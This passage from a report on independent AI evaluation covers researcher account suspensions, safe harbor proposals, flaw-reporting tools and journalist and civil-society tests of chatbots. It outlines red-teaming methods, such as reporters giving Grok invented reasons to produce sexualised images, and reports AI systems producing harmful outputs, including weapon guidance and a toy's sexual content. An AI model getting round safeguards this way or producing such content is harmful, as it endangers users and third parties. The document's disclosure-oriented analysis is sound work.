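- Researchers had to choose between closed systems, which had millions of users but revealed little of how they worked, and open models, which they could examine closely.

The conversations were informal, and Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people raised each theme. They call their sample skewed because it leaves out anyone who was deterred from doing the research, so the themes could understate the problem. But they were also arguing for new protections, which gave them reason to pay attention to obstacles.

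In a later talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that many researchers outside the elite groups feared losing their accounts, and that some may also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. A promise not to sue or suspend anyone would do little to ease the worry about jobs, since a company can decline to hire a critic without giving a reason. Longpre added that a researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models has to track down the right person at each company, and may not know who else is using a vulnerable model.

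Researchers' choice of which systems to test may also reflect a fear of suspension. Longpre and colleagues observed that most outside research concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Researchers can run Llama on their own computers, with no account to lose, and OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. But Llama also gave them closer access to the model, and OpenAI's products were powerful and widely used, so researchers might have made much the same choices without that fear.

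### Reid Southen and Midjourney

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney for copying.

Southen found that Midjourney's image generator could produce pictures that closely resembled scenes from well-known films. The company repeatedly suspended his account without a refund, so continuing could soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked banned users' credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

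Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. In its terms at the time, the company warned anyone whose deliberate infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly his own account of a dispute. Midjourney had some reason to be suspicious, because someone who wanted to sell copies of film stills would type much the same prompts. That might explain the first suspension, but it is a weaker excuse for the later ones, because the company could have asked him what he was doing.

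The line about coming to find people no longer appears in Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), but a test like Southen's would still be risky. Midjourney can ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason", and it gives no refund for the current subscription period. It allows each person only one account and forbids automated tools, which rules out most large-scale testing. Anyone who uses the service to try to infringe copyright may face legal action, with no stated exception for someone trying to show that infringement is possible.

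### Precedents from social media

Social media researchers had similar experiences earlier. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that they had collected data without permission and put people's privacy at risk. The researchers also lost access to Facebook data they were using for other projects, including a study of vaccine misinformation, and those projects stopped too.

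Researchers cancelled, suspended or altered more than 100 studies of X, formerly Twitter, according to a survey that Reuters reported on in 2023. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership body for people who study technology companies, ran the survey. Many respondents feared that X would sue them, and the company had sued a non-profit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that summer. But X had also ended free access to its data earlier in the year, which alone would probably have stopped some of the projects.

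These precedents show that technology companies sometimes act against researchers and that researchers change their plans as a result, but these cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Facebook could cite its users' privacy. An AI company would find it harder to justify a ban that way, because someone testing a chatbot mostly studies answers to their own prompts. An AI company also has less need to go to court, because it can usually stop a tester by closing an account.

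### How much research has fear prevented?

The most recent survey evidence comes from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published in October 2026. The Coalition surveyed its own members, who don't take funding from large technology companies. Of the AI researchers who responded, 72% cited "Lack of Transparency from AI Developers" as a major barrier to their work. Among all respondents, 55% said the environment for their personal safety was getting worse.

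The Coalition's announcement gives these percentages without the number of respondents or the question wording, so it is hard to know how reliable they are. The Coalition campaigns for better access to data, and people who have run into obstacles are probably more likely to join, so its members' answers may not be typical of researchers in general.

Even if the figures are accurate, the 72% doesn't measure fear, because a company that keeps its systems secret will frustrate even researchers who aren't afraid of it. The figure on personal safety is more relevant, but the threats come from governments as well as companies. The Coalition mentions both researchers who face deportation and small non-profits that have received aggressive subpoenas from AI developers.

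Lack of money also prevents studies. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) described it as the pressure they faced most consistently. *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* summarised the previous year's survey, in which 85% of researchers called funding their most significant challenge and 60% faced barriers to getting essential data. A university team that never tests a chatbot for bias may have worried about losing its account, failed to get a grant, or both.

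The chilling effect is hard to measure because an abandoned study produces no paper, and the people who dropped it have little reason to say why. There is good evidence that companies' rules forbid useful tests, and some evidence that companies have suspended people for running them. The evidence that fear has changed what researchers do is weaker, consisting mainly of informal testimony and comparisons with social media. It makes some chilling effect likely but is not enough to estimate its size.

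Plenty of outside testing happens despite the rules. Researchers had published dozens of papers on jailbreaks and similar flaws by early 2024, and the Belfer Center later analysed 449 evaluation reports, some by invited testers. But these numbers can't show how many more studies there would have been under different rules, or whether, as the researchers' testimony suggests, the missing studies concerned the most sensitive risks.

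Better evidence could come from surveying a broad group of researchers, including those who have never tested an AI system, about projects they planned and dropped. The survey could ask them to distinguish fear of the company from lack of money or access. Another study could track how much testing each company's models receive before and after the company changes its rules, using companies that kept their rules the same as a comparison.

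## What support has come from academics?

Academics have signed an open letter calling for protection for independent evaluation, lobbied the US government, drafted procedures for reporting flaws, and built a tool based on those procedures. Much of this work comes from one network of researchers, several of whom test AI systems themselves. Their work is good evidence that people who do independent evaluation want others to accept it, but weaker evidence of what academics in general think.

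### The open letter of March 2024

The letter grew out of its organisers' experience of testing generative AI. Twenty-three people wrote the companion paper. Eight of them announced the letter in a post that also appeared on the blog of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Three of the eight were professors: Percy Liang at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan and Peter Henderson at Princeton. Four were students, including Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, and Ashwin Ramaswami, a law student at Georgetown.

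Not all of the 23 were academics. They included Reid Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney had repeatedly suspended, and Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a non-profit that wants communities to be able to find and reduce harmful flaws in AI systems. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, summarised the letter's three claims:

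- The public needs independent evaluation to understand high-impact generative AI systems and hold their developers accountable.
- AI companies' policies can chill this work.
- Companies should give good-faith researchers basic protections and more equitable access.

The letter's third claim would require the most of companies, because they would have to protect testers they hadn't chosen, as long as those testers acted in good faith. A company could agree that outside testing is valuable and that its rules discourage some of it, yet still want to choose the testers itself.

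Longpre and colleagues reported hundreds of signatures when they released the letter, and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, later reported more than 350. The organisers described the signatories as researchers, practitioners and advocates from many disciplines. Neither count separates university staff from people in industry or campaign groups, so the number of academics is probably well below the total.

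The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading conferences, published the companion paper in July 2024. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment, so its acceptance suggests that reviewers found the argument worth discussing, not that they or the conference endorsed it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) also argued in the published version, *Position*, that the access programmes some companies run for researchers were not enough, because the programmes had too little funding, represented too little of the research community and were not independent of corporate incentives.

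### Appeals to government

In 2024, academic researchers also filed a comment with the US Copyright Office supporting an exemption for generative AI research from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing access controls. The Office recommended against the exemption. An exemption would have covered every company, whereas the letter asked companies to make a voluntary promise. But it would have removed only one of the legal claims that a company might bring, and a company could still have closed a researcher's account.

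Policy briefs brought the argument to a new audience of legislators and officials. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that few of the companies that made the White House pledge in July 2023 had kept it almost a year later. Stanford HAI told policymakers that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protections for third-party research. Both briefs drew on the work behind the letter, so they added little independent evidence.

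### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

Safe harbors would protect researchers while they test, but researchers also need to know where to report the flaws they find. In 2024 participants at a workshop on third-party evaluation called for standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes and better ways to share information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That year researchers also tested a reporting process with hundreds of red teamers at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The red teamers received a description of what a model was meant to do and wrote reports with statistical evidence of its flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes.

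In 2025, 34 people with ties to 24 organisations turned these ideas into a detailed proposal. According to Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, it was meant to solve the problem that many researchers don't report the flaws they find and others tell only one company. That can leave many people exposed, because similar systems often share the same flaws.

The proposal has three parts. The first is a standard flaw report, which lists the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also include how often the output appears. A screenshot of one dangerous medical answer could show a rare accident, but a report that 30 of 100 similar questions produced such answers would give the company a much better reason to act.

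Under the second part, companies would publish rules for testers, promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them, and pay bounties for finding flaws. Bounties often cover only security holes, and the proposal would extend them to safety problems. Companies would also let researchers report anonymously and stay in contact while staff reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many companies offered only an email address, which made this difficult.

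The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each flaw report to everyone who might need to act on it, from the model's developer to companies that had built apps on the model. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would decide the length of the delay and help handle requests for more time.

The 34 included people affiliated with Google and Microsoft, so the idea had some support inside the industry, though they may not have spoken for their employers. People from HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence, whose reporting platforms Longpre and Appel recommend, also took part. These organisations know a lot about handling reports, but they could gain business if developers followed the advice.

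### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an open-source website that puts part of the proposal into practice. In the paper describing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) pointed out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in all the forms.

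Suppose the criminologist who tested ChatGPT finds that it does rate people from some ethnic groups as more likely to commit crimes. Reporting this through FLARE-AI would involve four main steps:

1. The criminologist answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Three noes would probably make this a hazard report. A yes to the last question stops the process and brings up directions to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence can be a crime.
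2. They identify the system, describe the flaw and choose the types of harm it could cause. Only six fields are compulsory. Up to 30 are available, including steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files and any plans to publish. The form has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, since a slight bias may do little to one person but a lot across millions of conversations.
3. They download the finished report, in a format that other organisations' software can read. The site doesn't need to keep a copy.
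4. They choose who should receive it from a list of developers, government agencies and flaw databases. The site preselects likely recipients based on the report.

An example report in the paper describes how a researcher extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models by exploiting features the company offered to software developers. It rates the flaw as high in severity and uncommon in prevalence, explains the method and gives a plan to disclose it within 30 days. It also notes that the attack may have violated OpenAI's terms of service. A reporter who discloses a possible violation may be giving the company evidence against themselves, and FLARE-AI can't stop the company from using it. Longpre and colleagues write that safe harbors for good-faith researchers remain essential.

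One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The university says the center's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known security vulnerability. This covers some of the work the 2025 proposal gave to its coordination center, although a process designed for security may be less suited to the criminologist's finding about bias.

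To refine the tool, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the problems these tests revealed, such as missing "unknown" options. People who receive reports wanted more detail, while those who file them wanted a short form, so the site shows extra questions only when they are relevant. The team also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply the reporter had done something wrong.

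These sessions tested whether people could use the form. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European, so researchers elsewhere may have needs that the team didn't hear about. When Zhu and colleagues announced the tool, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

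### Agreement on deeper access

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, governments, civil society and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their consensus statement, published in July, they reported a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access to models and to the companies behind them allows outsiders to scrutinise both more thoroughly. They added that secure procedures could make such access possible. Ideally, an evaluator could not see a model's internal parameters directly, and the developer could not see exactly which tests the evaluator ran.

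This is a fairly modest point of agreement, since few people would deny that evaluators can check more when they have more access. The participants left AI policy out of their discussion, so they weren't calling on companies to grant this access. They also listed the right level of access for each kind of evaluation as an open question. The organisers had revised the statement over several rounds to find points of broad agreement, which tends to remove the most contested claims.

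The consensus is also more about invited evaluators than about people like Southen, who test through ordinary accounts and need protection more than deeper access.

### How much the support proves

Open letters attract people who already agree with them, and nobody knows how many researchers read this one and decided not to sign. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never heard of it. Longpre and Appel wrote that thousands of independent researchers could help find and fix flaws, so the 350 signatories, not all of them researchers, may be a small share of the people concerned. A survey of a random sample of AI researchers would be better evidence of their views.

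The later projects also share some people with the letter. Seven of the 18 people who wrote the FLARE-AI paper had worked on the safe harbor paper two years earlier. Their continued work shows commitment, but it also means the papers don't come from entirely separate groups of academics reaching the same conclusion.

Many of these supporters have an interest in the outcome. Researchers who test AI systems would face less risk under a safe harbor and might find it easier to publish. ARVA disclosed that an existing grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation helped pay for its time on the letter. These interests don't make the supporters' arguments wrong. People who run these tests are well placed to know what gets in their way, and anyone can check what they say about companies' terms. Their prediction that safe harbors would improve norms is harder to check, and the number of people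 who signed the letter doesn't make that prediction more likely to be true.

The signatures are more useful as evidence of a norm among researchers, at least on Brennan's less demanding account. They provide little evidence of what researchers expect of one another, which matters on Bicchieri's account. If researchers routinely used a tool like FLARE-AI and criticised colleagues who published dangerous flaws without reporting them first, that would be better evidence of a norm than more signatures. According to Longpre and colleagues, many people who find jailbreaks still post them on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

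### Researchers who want something different

Outright academic opposition to safe harbors is hard to find. That may reflect agreement, or it may be because few academics would bother to publish a rebuttal of an open letter. Most of the visible disagreement is about what outside evaluators need most.

Charnock and colleagues, who study pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, see shallow access as the main problem. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what this means in practice. A promise not to suspend someone's account wouldn't help an evaluator who has too little time or information to run a rigorous test. The September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators also calls for closer access, for a small number of organisations. Closer access is compatible with a safe harbor, but a company could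 grant either one and use it as an excuse to refuse the other.

Academics also differ on how much voluntary promises can achieve. Some had warned that a patchwork of company policies could create an appearance of openness while leaving other obstacles in place. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were more hopeful, arguing that a company with a voluntary safe harbor and a disclosure programme could learn to turn reports into fixes, which might lead to deeper change. Which view is right probably depends on whether the company gives anyone the time and authority to fix what outsiders report.

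*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) focuses more on what happens after a researcher finds a serious flaw. Both authors work outside universities. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They agree that researchers may be afraid to report flaws, and they blame secrecy agreements as well as usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find jailbreaks that help people make chemical or biological weapons, but participants must promise not to disclose their findings without the company's consent. In Anthropic's programme, this applies even after the company has fixed the flaw.

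Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also warn governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish the criteria they use to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and eventually an independent clearinghouse would grade reports and coordinate fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a first step towards such a body, but note that it depends on companies choosing to take part.

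Barton-Cooper's experience shows why they want more than legal protection. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A safe harbor could have protected Barton-Cooper's account, but it wouldn't have required xAI to investigate the report.

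## What do journalists contribute, and what do they risk?

Journalists test AI systems themselves, publicise other people's tests, and sometimes sign or report on calls to protect testers. Their own tests contribute the most, because they produce new evidence and reporters usually ask the company for a response before publishing. The risk to journalists has so far been modest. Many of their tests use ordinary questions that break no rules, and the best-known accusation against a news organisation, OpenAI's claim that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT, arose in a lawsuit the newspaper started.

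### Four tests from 2025 and 2026

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to run the largest of these tests. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real audience searches. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

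Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented a joke from a satirical programme as fact.

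The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they fear losing audiences to AI assistants and want regulators to make broadcasters' content easier to find. Hiding the assistants' names stopped reviewers from favouring one company, but could not prevent them from judging all four too harshly. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one. Some of that improvement may have come from easier questions. The organisers had to choose them further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

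The models have also changed since then. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting. The best systems got more than 90% right in multiple-choice format but did worse when they had to write their own answers.

The companies said little about the EBU's findings. Reuters said it had asked them for comment, but its report in The Express Tribune (2025) quoted only general statements they had made earlier.

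The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower skill in February 2025. According to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search would return the original article in the first three results.

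The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and ChatGPT expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. The researchers acknowledged that few people use chatbots this way. They ran each query only once, so another run would probably have given somewhat different results. They contacted all the companies. OpenAI and Microsoft replied, but neither addressed the findings.

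In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, the social network X announced limits on what Grok would produce. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters checked whether the problem persisted by uploading fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asking Grok to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses. They also gave Grok invented reasons to refuse, such as that the person in the photo was a shy colleague who had been abused as a child.

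The Irish Examiner's longer version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Five days after first asking for comment, they tried another 43 prompts and got 29 such images. The lower rate could reflect a change to Grok or a difference in the prompts, and xAI didn't say which. The company didn't address detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

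The reporters also ran the same or nearly the same prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the test, because it shows that xAI's competitors had managed to prevent the behavior.

Journalists report good results too. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. All six chatbots corrected the mistake in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which asked about a monastery that Russia had shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did,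 although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

NPR got more detailed responses than the other testers. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context, but said that some answers had since been updated. Microsoft's Bing search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared. That is a visible response to an outside test, but a narrow one if Bing still gives bad summaries for similar questions that NPR didn't ask.

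### Publicising other people's tests

News coverage takes findings to people who would never read a technical report. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) did this for research by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. Journalists also report on one another's work. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) discussed a test in which the magazine Wired asked chatbots about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers.

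Coverage can also mislead, because a headline has room for one number and little explanation of what it measures. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time. An answer could fail for inaccuracy, bias or its choice of sources, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reported that AI search engines were "confidently wrong" over 60% of the time when citing news. That figure, from the Tow Center, covered all incorrect answers, including the few in which a chatbot had expressed doubt.

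Good coverage reports more than one test of the same system. Euronews (2025) reported that the French company Mistral's chatbot had repeated falsehoods 37% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard. It also cited a report in the newspaper Les Echos that the chatbot had repeated false claims about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. A reader who sees all three figures is less likely to treat any one of them as the chatbot's true error rate.

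### Support for protection

ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* includes journalists among the more than 300 early signatories of the March 2024 open letter but doesn't give their number. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of journalists' views, because many newsrooms discourage reporters from signing petitions about subjects they cover. Reporting on the letter was an easier way to help. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, published on the technology site VentureBeat, described the proposed protections as covering researchers, journalists and artists. Two of the letter's organisers told her that OpenAI's accusation against The New York Times showed why such protections were important.

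### Did The New York Times "hack" ChatGPT?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to train AI models. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages from those articles almost word for word. To get these examples, someone had to prompt the chatbot until it did something OpenAI didn't want it to do, which is much like red teaming.

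OpenAI's first public answer was fairly mild. Fortune (2024) reported that in a January blog post the company called this kind of copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times might have manipulated its prompts and picked the best examples from many attempts.

The following month OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, this time alleging that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". In a passage of the motion quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI said that getting the results took tens of thousands of attempts. It said the person had exploited a bug, used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, and pasted in parts of the articles that ChatGPT was supposed to reproduce.

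A lawyer for the Times replied that the newspaper was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had not accused the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported that the Times, in its court reply in March, said it had needed to prompt the model with only the first few words or sentences of an article to make it produce the text.

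The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If ChatGPT can continue an article for several paragraphs beyond the prompt, even one success is evidence that it can reproduce the text. The number of failed attempts matters much more for estimating how likely ordinary users are to see such copies. The same distinction applies to most red teaming.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claims that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reported that he relied partly on the hundreds of pages of examples from the Times. But at that stage a US judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, so his ruling didn't show that the Times was right about its prompts.

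The hacking accusation came up again in a dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. News organisations wanted the logs partly to rebut it, according to a report carried by LexisNexis, while OpenAI said that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to the case. The logs could help settle the matter by showing whether people who weren't gathering evidence also received copies of articles. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reported that Judge Ona Wang considered them relevant to both the alleged infringement and OpenAI's claim of manipulation. Stein upheld the order to hand them over, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

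No court appears to have decided whether the hacking claim was true. By November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide central issues without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). They were now arguing about fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a 76-page brief in which the publishers argued that the rule didn't cover the use of their articles.

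The episode is weak evidence that AI companies threaten journalists, since OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit and didn't sue the Times over the prompts. Reuters, NPR and the Tow Center did not report any account suspensions or legal threats from companies over their tests. But a freelance reporter who had broken the same terms of use could reasonably find the word "hack" alarming, especially without lawyers like the Times's.

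### Do security researchers' rules suit reporters?

Safe harbors can cover journalists. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal for social media that would have protected them as well as researchers. The difficulty is in the conditions of the safe harbors proposed for AI, which borrow from computer security the practice of telling the company first and publishing later, but a reporter's main duty is to the public.

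**Warning the company.** Reporters already contact companies before publishing, but they do it to get a response and usually allow days rather than months. xAI had less than two weeks between Reuters' first request for comment and publication. A reporter may not want to warn the company during a test, because it could correct the answers to only the questions it knew about. Early notice does less damage once the reporter has saved the answers. A duty to notify the company shortly before publication would therefore suit most newsrooms, as long as the company couldn't use it to delay the story.

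Waiting 90 days to publish makes sense for a flaw that few people know about and that the company can fix. It would be a poor rule for the Grok story. People had already used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images, so silence would have done little to keep the method from abusers. It would also have kept the results from the public until late April, although the European Commission had opened an investigation in January. If a reporter found a new way to get instructions for a weapon, waiting would be much more reasonable.

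An employee might tell a reporter about a flaw and supply the prompt that triggers it. If the company requires flaw reports to include the exact prompt and how the tester found it, it may be able to work out who talked. An anonymous report wouldn't protect the employee if only a few employees knew the prompt. To protect sources, a safe harbor for the press would need to let reporters describe the behavior without explaining how they learned of it.

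Some safe harbors might also require testers to identify themselves in advance. The company would then know which reporter was investigating it, and could more easily give that reporter unusually good answers.

### Which tests would count as good faith?

The US Department of Justice's definition of good faith covers only work done "solely" to find or correct flaws, which is awkward for journalists because newspapers also want to inform readers and sell subscriptions. But academics want publications and promotion too, so a sensible reading can't exclude everyone who has another motive.

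On that reading, the tests described above would probably come out as follows:

| Test | Good faith? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Yes | Harmless questions, with a published guide to help developers reduce errors |
| Tow Center | Probably | Harmless queries, though wrong citations are only loosely a safety problem |
| Reuters | Yes | The reporters used photos of themselves and one another, asked for no nudity and exposed a risk to other people |
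| NPR | Yes | Harmless questions about whether chatbots spread propaganda |
| The New York Times | Probably not | The main purpose was to gather evidence for a lawsuit |

The EBU and NPR tests would hardly need protection, because asking a chatbot about the news is a normal use of the product. Reuters needed it more, since its reporters deliberately asked for the kind of image that AI companies usually forbid. Their care over consent was essential, because using photos of strangers could have harmed those people and would probably have failed the definition, however important the story was. A lawyer told Reuters that people who create nonconsensual sexualised images can face criminal prosecution in Britain. A company's promise not to sue wouldn't protect a reporter from that.

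A reporter would also fail the definition by publishing a working prompt for making a weapon, or by extracting and printing other people's private conversations. In both cases the reporter could have shown that the flaw existed without spreading the harmful material.

The Times is a harder case. OpenAI told the court that it had committed to fixing the bug, so the newspaper's prompts may have helped to correct a flaw, but only as a side effect of building a claim for damages. Leaving such work out of a safe harbor doesn't make it improper, and it seems fair to let the courts deal with it. But excluding everyone who has a dispute with an AI company would be a mistake. It would shut out artists such as Reid Southen, as well as any Times reporter who wanted to test ChatGPT's medical advice in good faith while the newspaper's lawyers pursued the copyright claim.

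Financial ties can also make a publisher too gentle with an AI company. OpenAI had signed 17 licensing deals with news organisations by February 2025, according to the Tow Center's article, and a publisher that depends on income from a deal has a reason not to embarrass the company. Readers can judge a test better if the publisher discloses both lawsuits and deals.

Much would depend on who applied the definition. Reuters has a strong claim to good faith, but a company that answers Reuters's questions with "Legacy Media Lies" is unlikely to agree. Reporters would need an outsider to make the decision, or at least to hear appeals.

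## What does civil society contribute, and who is left out?

Civil society groups support outside testing with joint statements, proposals, public events, scorecards rating companies, and their own product tests. The product tests can have the most visible results, because companies have sometimes acted on them within days. Groups without much money or computing power often play a lesser role, supplying data or language skills to evaluations that others control.

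### Statements and proposals

In November 2023 governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for an international summit on AI safety. Civil society groups led by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, responded with a joint communiqué. They argued that companies should not assess their own work and that research meant to inform AI policy should be independent of the industry. The open letter on safe harbors, published four months later, expressed the same distrust of self-assessment. But the groups were mainly advising governments on whose evidence to rely on, while the letter was a request to companies to tolerate uninvited testers.

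In a 2022 report, the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against bias in AI, examined whether bounties like those paid for finding security holes could reward people who find harms such as discrimination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on this report for their hope that disclosure programmes could lead to deeper change.

Twitter had tried such a bounty in 2021, offering prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped users' pictures. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the $3,500 first prize by generating artificial faces and altering them to show that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Twitter had already begun to phase out automatic cropping, so the contest mainly documented the problem.

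### Public events and product tests

At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make chatbots produce outputs they shouldn't. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran the event with Humane Intelligence and other partners. Each tester had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The testers held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight developers.

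The organisers gave the models code names, so readers of the published results could not tell whose model had failed. This probably made it easier to persuade competing companies to take part, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether a particular company had fixed a particular flaw.

The 2024 event, which tried out a process for reporting flaws, had a clearer outcome. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Institute staff reviewed the reports, paid cash bounties and changed the model's documentation where a report showed it was incomplete or misleading. Such changes help people decide whether to use a model, but they don't change how it behaves.

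Organisers also influence what the public can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

Groups that test products independently don't have this problem, because they write their own instructions. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on four AI toys. Its researchers talked to the toys for ten minutes to an hour at a time, since safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. It told the testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes.

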